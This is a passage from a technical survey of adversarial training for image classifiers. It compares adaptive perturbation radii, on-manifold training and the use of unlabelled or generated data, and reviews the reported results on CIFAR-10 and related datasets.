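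They prove that a fixed radius r does little harm when little of the data lies within r of the Bayes optimal boundary. If that share is at most α, the best robust classifier at radius r has a clean error at most α above the lowest possible. For example, if 2% of the data lies within 0.1 of the boundary, robustness at radius 0.1 need not lower clean accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, given unlimited data. Slightly exceeding a suitable radius can do much more harm. They state that, for some well-separated data on a line, it makes the best robust classifier and the best ordinary one disagree on half of all inputs.

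Their only theorem about sample size concerns clean error. The learner replaces each training example with random points from its ball, using c = 1/2, and gives each new input the label of the nearest of these points. If each input's label is certain, the clean error falls below any chosen level with enough examples. The number they prove is enough contains the factor (3√d/r)ᵈ, where r is again a radius at which little of the data lies near the boundary. For d = 10 and r = 0.1, this factor alone is about 6 × 10¹⁹.

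Ordinary nearest neighbour also reaches low clean error on such data without the extra points, so the theorem shows that the variable balls do no lasting harm to clean accuracy, but not that they reduce the number of examples needed. It also gives no guarantee for the adaptive robust loss.

### Methods that choose a radius for each example

On CIFAR-10, the rule with c = 1/2 would give every image an L-infinity radius of at least 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. Most practical methods instead keep 8/255 as an upper limit and weaken the attack on examples that are difficult for the model, so the attack strength depends more on the model's decision boundary than on the distance between classes.

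*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which sets each example's radius to its margin, the distance from the example to the current model's decision boundary. Training finds the shortest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, then lowers the loss at that point. This pushes the boundary away, so the radius can grow as training continues. However, a badly placed boundary gives a misleading radius. An MMA-trained network was still confident about blurred images, despite the varying radius. When Kienitz and colleagues tested it on the 132 CIFAR-10 blends, it gave 93% of them the same label as the original image, with an average confidence of 98%.

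Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the attack early and trains on weaker adversarial examples, but their perturbations are not necessarily smaller. Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, found that FAT's examples still lay on the surface of the perturbation ball, like those from standard adversarial training.

Yang and Xu's own method, data-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT), changes the radius after each pass through the data. A second classifier, trained only on clean images, judges how far the latest adversarial example has crossed into another class. Its score s is the probability of the most likely class minus that of the correct class, after some smoothing. If ε is the upper limit, the next radius is

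$$\varepsilon_{\text{next}}=\min\left\{\varepsilon,\ \frac{\rho}{s}\,\varepsilon_{\text{current}}\right\},$$

where ρ is the permitted overshoot (a setting, not the distance ρ(x) above). With ρ = 0.2, a current radius of 8/255 and a score of 0.5, the radius falls to 3.2/255. If the score then drops to 0.1, the radius doubles to 6.4/255. Yang and Xu raise ρ during training, so the network sees mild attacks first and stronger ones later. They also tried fixed steps of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 over 255, but the rule above worked better. Instance-adaptive adversarial training, which Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed in 2019, uses a similar idea with a different rule for adjusting the radius.

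In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training needs strong attacks on examples near the decision boundary. They selected images that the model classified correctly but that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 could cause it to misclassify. Cutting the training perturbation for these images to a tenth of its usual size, or to zero, hardly changed the network's final robustness, and cutting it to a tenth improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other correctly classified images greatly reduced robustness. Their full method, RAAT, combines the smaller radius with a term that encourages consistent predictions, so its gains do not come from the radius alone.

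The table gives CIFAR-10 results. The robust accuracies are under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, at an L-infinity radius of about 8/255.

| Method | Source of the figures | Clean accuracy, fixed radius → method | Robust accuracy, fixed radius → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAT | Yang and Xu | 84.7% → 88.3% | 43.7% → 43.3% |
| DAAT | Yang and Xu | 84.7% → 88.3% | 43.7% → 44.3% |
| MMA | Wang and colleagues | 83.5% → 85.5% | 49.9% → 37.2% |
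| RAAT | Wang and colleagues | 82.9% → 83.7% | 46.7% → 47.9% |

The MMA row is the least reliable comparison, because Wang and colleagues collected its scores from different papers and the fixed-radius network also averaged its weights over training. Still, MMA's robust accuracy is so much lower that its gain in clean accuracy doesn't show greater efficiency. Other methods give examples near the boundary more weight instead of attacking them more weakly. This opposite policy did little better in the same comparison, where two such methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, reached 37.7% and 39.6% robust accuracy.

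DAAT and RAAT improved both clean and robust accuracy, while FAT gained clean accuracy but lost a little robustness. All these results are for the full training set, so they do not show how many images DAAT or RAAT would need to match training with a fixed radius.

Yang and Xu also let DAAT's radius rise to 1.25 times the usual limit for examples that resisted attack. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.9% to 51.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.9%. This fits the idea that well-separated examples can support larger balls, but they do not report training with the radius fixed at that larger size, which might have improved robust accuracy as much.

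### Training without the hardest images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, kept the radius fixed and removed training images instead. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by how often the model misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

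Hard images are much less useful for adversarial training than for ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 77.6% clean accuracy with only the 10,000 hardest images, close to the 78.5% it reached with the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training reached 61.6% clean accuracy and 39.6% robust accuracy when trained on the easiest images, but only 19.9% and 8.7% when trained on the hardest. That robust accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can only memorise hard images. A network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if they were in its training set, but had 0% if they were left out.

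This could explain why Wang and colleagues lost so little robustness by weakening attacks near the boundary. If training at full strength on a difficult image does not make similar test images robust, using a smaller radius for that image reduces test robustness very little.

The results also weaken the premise that false labels are why robustness is hard to achieve. Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, a tenth of the training set. Clean accuracy fell, but robust accuracy stayed close to that of a network trained with the correct labels. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images did reduce robust accuracy. The images least suited to a fixed ball therefore seem to contribute little to robustness even when their labels are right.

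The perturbation size matters for these images. Removing the hardest tenth of the training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 52.6% at a radius of 8/255 and from 72.0% to 72.6% at 4/255, but lowered robust accuracy slightly at 2/255, from 83.0% to 82.7%. This would be expected if some images are useful at small radii and harmful at large ones, although Lee and colleagues did not test a smaller radius for the hard images alone.

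Instead, they softened the labels, setting the target confidence in the correct class below 100% and lowering it further for harder images. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% and left clean accuracy at 87.1%. Softening all labels equally, by the same average amount, raised robust accuracy only to 52.0%. The 54.0% result is again a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at full dataset size.

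Of the results here, only removing images gave higher robust accuracy with a smaller training set. All 50,000 labelled images must still be collected, because ranking them by difficulty requires a training run on the full set. A random sample of 40,000 images would not give the same gain, because the gain depends on which images are removed.

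## What training along the data manifold improves

On-manifold adversarial training replaces the norm ball with perturbations along the data manifold, so that every altered image still looks like a real member of its class. This has improved clean accuracy, especially with few training images. But networks trained only on these perturbations have almost no robustness to perturbations within a norm ball, so later methods combine manifold information with a norm ball.

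### How on-manifold training works

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use a generative model that has both an encoder and a decoder. Each training example goes through four steps:

1. **Encode.** The encoder turns the image x into a latent code z.
2. **Perturb.** The adversary searches for a small change ζ to the code that raises the classifier's loss. No number in the code may change by more than η. The search works like PGD, except that it follows the gradient back through the decoder to the code.
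3. **Decode.** The decoder turns z + ζ into an altered image.
4. **Train.** The trainer updates the classifier to give the altered image the original label.

The objective has the same min-max form as before, with the inner maximum now over codes:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{n}\ \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta),\ y_n\big).$$

Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, with the label +1 on the right half and −1 on the left. The code is a single number, the angle a, and the decoder returns the point (cos a, sin a). The current model predicts +1 only when the first coordinate is above 0.3. It correctly classifies an example at 60°, whose first coordinate is 0.5. An adversary who may change the angle by 20° moves the example to 80°, where the first coordinate is 0.17 and the model is wrong. This point is still on the right half, so its correct label is +1,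 and training on it corrects a real mistake.

With a budget of 40°, the adversary could reach 100°, where the correct label is −1, and training would teach the model a false label. Stutz and colleagues therefore accept an altered image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original class is still the most likely one. To enforce this, they train a separate generative model for each class. When they used one generative model for all classes, the altered images crossed class boundaries too often, even with a smaller η, and clean accuracy was slightly worse than with ordinary training.

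Training along the data manifold does not require a generative model if some label-preserving changes are already known. For example, a slightly rotated letter A is still an A. In adversarial transformation training, the adversary searches over six numbers that control an image's shift, shear, scale and rotation, and the classifier trains on the worst combination within a permitted range. This method covers only the changes that someone thought to include, whereas a generative model's learned code can also vary things like the thickness of a pen stroke. However, the method uses no decoder, so it avoids the errors that a poor decoder would introduce into the images.

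### Clean accuracy with few images

Stutz and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of sample efficiency for a manifold-aware perturbation set. They varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and averaged the results of five networks at each size. One of their datasets, FONTS, consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a known formula. They therefore had the exact manifold for FONTS but had to learn it for the other datasets.

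| Data | Manifold | Effect of on-manifold training on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Exact | Large gain, especially with few images |
| FONTS | Learned | Gain largely preserved |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | Learned | Smaller but still clear gain |
| Fashion-MNIST | Learned | Little gain |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | Learned | Little gain |

The gain shrank as the manifold became harder to approximate. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial transformation training restored the gain and did better than training with random transformations of the same kind. The poor result on Fashion-MNIST therefore seems to come from the learned manifold, not from the idea of searching along it. The search also matters, since random changes to the codes were not effective.

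On-manifold training improves clean accuracy because an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary test error: an image that could really occur and that the classifier gets wrong. As Stutz and colleagues added training images, clean error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, even with ordinary training. For this perturbation set, needing fewer images to reach a given clean accuracy is therefore nearly the same as needing fewer to reach a given robustness to on-manifold attacks.

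The range of 250 to 40,000 counts only the images used to train the classifiers. The supplement gives the batch size and number of epochs for the generative models, but not the number of training images. If they were trained on all 240,000 EMNIST training images, a classifier trained on 250 images indirectly relied on nearly a thousand times as many. Those images also needed labels, because each class had its own generative model. On FONTS, the decoder exactly reproduced the process that generated the data. The experiment shows that knowledge of the manifold can replace some of the classifier's training images, but not that it reduces the total number of images needed.

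In the same experiments, adversarial training with an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the noise patterns in ball-based adversarial examples, which the network has to learn in addition to the real task. Half of the training images in each batch were unaltered, so the estimate applies to a mild form of adversarial training. It also doesn't cover how much data robust accuracy requires.

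They then trained networks on ball-based and on-manifold adversarial examples together. Compared with training on ball-based examples alone, this raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness to perturbations within the ball, moving the network along the trade-off between the two.

### Why ball attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues searched the true manifold of FONTS for the image closest to each ball-based adversarial example, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved at nearly right angles to the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours and found the same pattern.

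We would expect this of a well-trained classifier. If it is confident and correct on all the real images near x, its loss is close to zero along the manifold and hardly changes there. The gradient points where the loss rises fastest, so it must be at right angles to the manifold, just as the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to the contour line. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the manifold.

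Fixing errors along the manifold does little to stop norm-ball attacks. With more training images, networks with ordinary or on-manifold training made fewer clean errors, but these attacks succeeded about as often. For simple fully connected networks, the success rate stayed near 100% at every level of clean error. The success rate clearly depended on clean error only for networks trained on norm-ball adversarial examples. The main tests used 40 steps of an L-infinity attack at radius 0.3, and L2 attacks and attacks transferred from another network gave broadly similar results. The pattern is consistent with the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which holds for any choice of training perturbations.

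### Splitting adversarial risk into two directions

A model can be robust along the manifold and at right angles to it without being robust against the full ball, as the example with the narrow dips showed. Zhang and colleagues also proved the conditions necessary for robustness in those two directions to guarantee robustness against the full ball.

Adversarial risk is another name for robust error. Let R_adv(ε) be the risk when the adversary may use the whole L2 ball of radius ε, R_in(ε) the risk when it must stay on the manifold, and R_nor(ε) the risk when it may only move straight off the manifold. R_std is the ordinary error rate. If ε is small compared with the curvature of the manifold and the gaps between its parts, then

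$$R_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ R_{\text{std}}+R_{\text{nor}}(\varepsilon)+R_{\text{in}}(2\varepsilon)+R_{\text{near}}(\varepsilon),$$

where R_near is the share of inputs that are safe in both directions but lie close to a point that is vulnerable straight off the manifold.

For the proof, suppose the adversary fools the model by moving x to x′, at most ε away, and let p be the point on the manifold closest to x′. Then p is at most ε from x′, and so at most 2ε from x.

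- If the model gives p the wrong label for x, the adversary could have succeeded by moving along the manifold to p. R_in(2ε) counts this case, or R_std if p is x itself.
- If the model gives p the right label, then x′ is a successful attack straight off the manifold from p. R_nor counts this case if p is x. Otherwise x merely lies near a vulnerable point, and R_near counts it unless another term already has.

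The dips make the last term large. With 100 dips it is 99%, while the other three terms add up to 1%. If R_nor is zero, there can be no dips within reach, so R_near is also zero and the bound becomes R_std + R_in(2ε). On-manifold robustness therefore carries over to the ball only if the model is fully robust off the manifold, and even then the on-manifold robustness must hold at twice the radius. On-manifold training alone does not control R_nor.

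Zhang and colleagues infer that it might help to focus training on the off-manifold direction. They tried this on synthetic data with 1,000 training points and a known manifold. On a circle, at a radius of 0.1, the ball risk was 7.1% after ordinary training, 7.0% after ball training and 7.1% after training on random perturbations perpendicular to the circle. This test could hardly have separated the methods, because 6.4% of the circle is within 0.1 of a place where the true class changes. On a flat sheet in three dimensions, at a radius of 0.5, the risks were 24.7%, 18.6% and 25.0%, respectively. The bound held in both tests, but off-manifold training alone did no better than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of training points.

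### Training on both kinds of perturbation

If each kind of training leaves one direction unprotected, the obvious remedy is to use both. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested this on photographs in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. To get images that lie exactly on a known manifold, they trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest image StyleGAN could produce. The resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, each with a known code.

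Dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) finds two adversarial versions of each image, one by changing its pixels and one by changing its code, and minimises the sum of the two losses. Each pixel could change by up to 4/255 and each number in the code by up to 0.02. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-50 networks against 50-step PGD attacks on the pixels or on the code.

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Code attack |
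|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Norm ball | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| On-manifold | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| DMAT | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

On-manifold training raised clean accuracy by more than 3 points but gave no protection against the pixel attack. Ball training gave little protection against the code attack. DMAT kept nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy and was only 1 point less robust to the pixel attack than ball training, or about 2 points less if the network had to classify each image correctly under three different pixel attacks.

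Accuracy under the pixel attack fell further when Lin and colleagues started from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean loss against robustness. Adding code perturbations to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 69.9% to 73.2% but lowered accuracy under the pixel attack from 46.1% to 42.6%. They also tested DMAT on the original photographs, most of which lie off StyleGAN's manifold. It reached 74.7% clean accuracy and 34.6% under the pixel attack, compared with 71.1% and 37.3% for ball training.

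DMAT's clearest advantage was against attacks that neither training method had used. Its accuracy was 31.8% under an attack that adds artificial fog, compared with 19.8% for ball training, and 51.4% under an L2 attack, compared with 42.0%. The L2 result shows that training on perturbations along the manifold can help against norm-ball attacks, provided that training also includes perturbations from some norm ball.

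StyleGAN learned only from the 69,480 training photographs, so these gains did not depend on outside images. But every network used the full training set, so the results do not show how many images DMAT would save. DMAT also runs two attacks per image, which roughly doubles the computation.

### Using the tangent direction to choose which images to attack

Some perturbations within a norm ball point more along the data manifold than others. Yi, Lai and Li (2024) use this difference in *TART* to decide which images to attack during training. They argue that perturbations pointing mostly off the manifold distort the decision boundary and so reduce clean accuracy.

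Tangent direction guided adversarial training (TART) estimates the tangent space at each image, which is the set of directions in which the manifold runs at that point. To do this, Yi and colleagues train an encoder and decoder on the training images. They then vary one number in an image's code at a time, decode the results and record the main direction in which the image changes. During training, PGD finds an adversarial example in the usual ball, and TART projects the perturbation onto the tangent space. If the projection's length is at or above the batch median, the network trains on the adversarial example. Otherwise it trains on the clean image.

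On CIFAR-10, the average angle between the perturbation and the tangent space was 74°. At that angle, the tangential part is about 28% as long as the whole perturbation, so these attacks also point mostly off the manifold.

Yi and colleagues added TART to four existing training methods and tested the networks with AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Clean accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points and robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points. With standard adversarial training, for example, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.5% and robust accuracy from 35.9% to 36.6%. Robust accuracy was low partly because the networks were trained without random crops and flips, which would have made the stored tangent spaces invalid. All the networks were trained on the same number of images.

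The gains on CIFAR-10 may not come from the tangent directions. TART leaves half of each batch unaltered, which could raise clean accuracy no matter how that half is chosen, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained with a random half unaltered. Yi and colleagues also found that batches with larger tangential parts tended to have a lower loss. TART may therefore leave unaltered the images on which attacks do the most damage, much as DAAT and RAAT do without using the manifold.

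A test on synthetic data gives better evidence that direction matters. Yi and colleagues placed a hemisphere in a space of 100 to 400 dimensions, so that they knew its tangent spaces exactly, and compared TART with a reversed rule that attacks the examples with the smallest tangential parts. Both rules leave the same share of examples unaltered. In 100 dimensions, with four classes and a radius of 0.03, TART had 96.0% clean and 63.0% robust accuracy, compared with 91.7% and 55.9% for the reversed rule. TART had higher clean accuracy in every setting and higher robust accuracy in most, but in 400 dimensions at a radius of 0.05 the reversed rule had higher robust accuracy, 30.0% compared with 24.9%.

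Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that a model's error rates on clean and altered images differ by at most four times the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Adversarial images that leave the manifold do not overlap with clean ones. Even when half the batch is clean, the distance is about 0.5, so the bound is 2. The bound is uninformative in this case because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

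### Penalising attacks that leave the manifold

Manifold-constrained adversarial training (MCAT) keeps the L-infinity ball and charges the adversary a price for leaving the manifold. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, designed it for long-tailed data, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The adversary chooses the perturbation δ in the ball that maximises

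$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;-\;\lambda\, d_y(x+\delta).$$

The penalty d_y is the squared distance between the altered image's features and the closest features that a small generator for class y can produce. Features are the numbers that the network's last layer uses to choose a class. Suppose λ is 0.1, as in the experiments, and the adversary has two options: a loss of 2.0 at a squared distance of 10, or a loss of 1.5 at a squared distance of 2. The scores are 1.0 and 1.3, so it takes the second option. The adversary can still leave the manifold when the extra loss is greater than λd_y.

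MCAT also has a term that spreads the classes evenly in feature space. Xian and colleagues measured the effect of each part on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, where the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. They evaluated robustness with AutoAttack on the ordinary ball of radius 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Robust, overall | Robust, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adversarial training | 56.1% | 25.9% | 12.1% |
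| With manifold penalty | 56.3% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| With even class spacing | 56.5% | 28.6% | 14.9% |
| With both (MCAT) | 62.3% | 34.6% | 20.0% |

The second row directly tests whether training with a manifold-aware set helps against attacks within an unchanged norm ball. The penalty alone added 1.7 points overall and 3.7 points for rare classes, which have the fewest images. The full method added 8.7 points, about twice the sum of the gains from its two parts, and the paper does not explain the difference.

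Xian and colleagues varied the class imbalance but did not vary the dataset size separately. As the ratio between the largest and smallest class rose from 10 to 100, MCAT's lead over the best competing method grew from 1.2 to 3.4 points. If the largest class keeps CIFAR-100's full 500 images, the training set shrinks from about 19,600 to about 10,900 images over the same range. The growing lead could come from the smaller training set, the greater imbalance or both. The figures also need checking, because MCAT's robust accuracy at a ratio of 100 is 31.5% in this comparison but 34.6% in the main results for the same setting.

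The theory behind MCAT does not establish robustness over the full ball. Xian and colleagues claim that the risk against the full ball is at most the MCAT objective plus a term that shrinks as λ grows, but their proof adds the penalty to the adversary's score, whereas the training objective subtracts it. With subtraction, a large λ keeps the adversary close to the manifold, so a low training loss gives no assurance about the rest of the ball, which is the gap R_nor measures.

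The generators' training formula also has a problem. It pairs each image's features with an unrelated random code, so the best generator outputs the class average for every code. If the formula is taken literally, the penalty would draw attacks towards the average features of a class, which is a much cruder constraint than staying on the class's manifold.

### When there are too few images to learn the manifold

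Generative models are hardest to train when data is scarce, which is also when saving data matters most. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) study detectors that find cars in aerial images, with fewer than 1,000 labelled training images per dataset. They estimate that a generative model needs around 10,000 images, even when fine-tuned from an existing model, so they look for a substitute that needs less data.

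ARMOR uses the bounding boxes that annotators have already drawn around the cars. It blacks out everything outside the boxes instead of using a decoder, on the assumption that the background is irrelevant to the task. It puts a patch of random pixels on each car instead of running an adversarial search. Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning of a detector that already recognises cars, and continues with the masked and patched images. The last stage mixes in the original images, because the detector could otherwise learn that anything not black is a car.

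Wang, Lau and colleagues tested the ARMOR defence against patches meant to be printed and placed on a car's roof to hide the car from a detector. Some patches were designed without knowledge of the defence and others with full access to it. ARMOR kept the detector's confidence above 0.90 on clean images. Under attack, confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and tests with printed patches supported this result. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount but cannot change the rest of the image, so these results are not evidence about perturbations within a norm ball.

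ARMOR is linked to the data manifold only by analogy, because a car on a black background is not a natural aerial image and the method does not estimate the manifold. It is closer to adversarial transformation training, since in both cases people specify which changes should not matter. Bounding boxes carry more of this information than class labels do, which may be why ARMOR works with so few images. The 0.32 gain over other defences does not show how many more images they would need to match it.

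## Whether extra data should shape the set or enlarge the training set

Suppose a researcher has 50,000 labelled photographs and finds half a million more without labels. The researcher could use the new photographs to estimate the data manifold and shape the perturbation set around each labelled example. Or they could use a classifier to guess the missing labels, add the photographs to the training set, and keep the norm ball as the perturbation set. Similarly, they could use a generative model either to perturb the codes of existing images, as in Stutz and colleagues and in DMAT, or to produce new images. For robustness to perturbations within a norm ball, enlarging the training set has brought gains several times larger than shaping the perturbation set, although the figures come from separate experiments.

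### Pseudo-labels in the Gaussian model

A pseudo-label is a label guessed by a classifier. Pseudo-labels suit robust learning because a labelled dataset is often large enough to give an accurate classifier but too small to give a robust one. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that they work in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, using three steps:

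1. Average yx over the labelled examples. This gives a first classifier with low clean error and high robust error.
2. Use the first classifier to label the unlabelled examples.
3. Average again, this time over the unlabelled examples and their pseudo-labels.

In the earlier case with 100 million dimensions, a classifier trained on one labelled example had a clean error of 0.003%, while robust learning needed 117 labelled examples. That classifier gives almost every unlabelled example the correct pseudo-label, so 117 unlabelled examples are nearly as useful as 117 labelled ones. The learner therefore needs one label instead of 117, but about the same total number of examples.

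The method also works with a much worse first classifier. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the method needs nine times as many examples, according to the earlier formula for random label errors. The theorem's guarantee uses 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the corresponding supervised guarantee uses labelled ones, which more than covers this increase. The factor of 72 does not grow with the dimension.

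The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to the total number of labelled and unlabelled examples, because a learner given labels for every example could always ignore some of those labels.

Irrelevant examples increase the number of relevant ones that self-training needs. Carmon and colleagues show that if half the unlabelled examples come from the two clouds and the rest are pure noise, self-training needs twice as many relevant examples as it would without the noise, and therefore four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

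Two other papers from 2019 reached similar conclusions. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* concludes that, with unlabelled data, robust generalisation in a Gaussian mixture can be almost as easy as ordinary generalisation. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* finds that unlabelled examples match labelled ones up to a constant factor in a simple statistical setting. Unlabelled examples work well partly because the clouds are centred at μ and −μ, so the data spread out most along the line through μ. Unlabelled examples reveal this line, and a label is needed only to tell which end belongs to which class.

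### The same exchange for any class of models

*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) extends this use of unlabelled examples in place of labelled ones to any class of models and any fixed perturbation set. Its main result assumes that some model in the class has no robust errors.

They begin with a learner that already knows which inputs can occur. The learner discards every model that gives different labels within the perturbation set of some possible input, since they assume there is a model that never does this. Each remaining model is either right or wrong about a whole perturbation set, so its clean error equals its robust error and ordinary learning is enough.

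Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3 on a line, the adversary can move them by up to 0.4, and each model is a threshold. A threshold at 0.7 assigns different labels to points in the perturbation set of the input 0.5, so the learner discards it. The only thresholds left are those between the two groups, at about 1.4 to 1.6, and those beyond all the data. One label from each group is then enough to choose among them. The learner has used its knowledge of the data to narrow down the models without changing the perturbation set.

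The number of labels needed is proportional to VC_U divided by the permitted error, plus a term for the chance of failure. VC_U is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way while keeping one label throughout each input's perturbation set. It is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension and can be far smaller. Attias and colleagues give VC_U as 1/γ² for linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with L2 balls of radius γ as the perturbation sets. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the VC dimension of linear classifiers is 3,073, but VC_U is 100 when γ is 0.1 and 25 when γ is 0.2.

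A larger perturbation set therefore reduces the number of labels needed, as long as some model is still robust to it, because larger sets rule out more models before the learner receives any labels. This is the reverse of the saving from shrinking the set.

A real learner has only a sample of unlabelled inputs, so Attias and colleagues use a procedure much like that of Carmon and colleagues. A first classifier learns from the labelled examples and assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled ones, and a robust learner then trains on the pseudo-labelled examples. The number of labels needed depends on VC_U, up to logarithmic factors, and the procedure needs about as many unlabelled examples as a supervised method would need labelled ones. For some classes, a few labels are enough where a supervised method would need arbitrarily many. The total number of examples, labelled and unlabelled, does not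 fall below the known lower bound for supervised robust learning.

The guarantee weakens when every model makes some robust errors. If the best robust error in the class is 10%, the procedure guarantees an error of at most about 30%. For some classes, no learner restricted to so few labels can guarantee less than about 15%. To come close to 10% in general, a learner needs at least as many labels as the lower bound for supervised learning, even if it knows the exact input distribution. Robust errors on CIFAR-10 are well above zero, so the weaker guarantee is more relevant for images.

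### Extra photographs

Carmon and colleagues tested pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They used an ordinary classifier to assign the pseudo-labels, then trained a second network on all 550,000 images using TRADES with L-infinity balls of radius 8/255. The second network reached 62.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for TRADES on the labelled images alone.

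The extra images had no such effect without the ball. Ordinary training on the same 550,000 images produced a network with 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Two strong forms of data augmentation, which crop, mask or recolour existing training images instead of adding new ones, raised clean accuracy but added essentially nothing to robustness.

Researchers can use SVHN to test directly how much the labels matter, because its extra images have true labels that they can hide. The networks below were tested against PGD attacks at a radius of 4/255.

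| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

True labels added only 0.4 points to a gain of 10.7. The result was similar in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, where adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of images with labels.

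More images bring diminishing returns. Carmon and colleagues got about half of their gain from the first 100,000 images, although they warn that tuning difficulties make the trend hard to measure. The weight given to the unlabelled images also matters. Carmon and colleagues filled half of each training batch with labelled images and half with unlabelled ones, so each unlabelled image counted for a tenth as much as a labelled one. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that a slightly larger share for the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy further. Reducing their share gradually removed the gain.

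### Generated images

Later work replaced collected photographs with images from diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove random noise from images in many small steps and can therefore turn pure noise into a new image. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that an earlier method by Gowal and colleagues reached around 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 million generated images, and that the best method of this kind on the RobustBench leaderboard uses a few hundred million.

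Ghosh and colleagues also ask how many of these images a network needs. They prefer images near the decision boundary, and find them in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and record the features it computes for each extra image.
2. Group the features into clusters with k-means, a standard method that represents each cluster by its centre.
3. For each image, compare the distances to the two closest centres. A small difference suggests that the image lies between two classes.
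4. Keep the images with the smallest differences, along with some from further away. A selection with too many boundary images leads to overfitting.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a radius of about 8/255. The full sets contain 500,000 photographs and 1 million generated images.

| Share of extra images used | Photographs, random | Photographs, selected | Generated, random | Generated, selected |
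|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 52.6% | 55.8% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| All | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

A random fifth of the photographs (100,000) produced 53% of the full gain, in line with the estimate of Carmon and colleagues, while a selected fifth produced 91%. The generated images did about as well as the photographs in every row, but there were twice as many of them, so it took roughly two generated images to match one photograph.

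Selection shortens training, but all the candidate images must still be collected or generated first. To generate fewer images, Ghosh and colleagues adjusted a diffusion model to produce mainly boundary images. Training on 200,000 of these gave a robust accuracy of 57.4%, only 1 percentage point below the result with all one million ordinary images. Generation and training together took 15.7 hours on one processor instead of 61.

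This preference for boundary images is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that the hardest CIFAR-10 images contribute little to robustness or even reduce it. However, Lee and colleagues measured difficulty by errors during training, while the work favoring boundary images measured it by position between clusters. The images that help may be close to a boundary but still easy enough for an adversarially trained network to learn.

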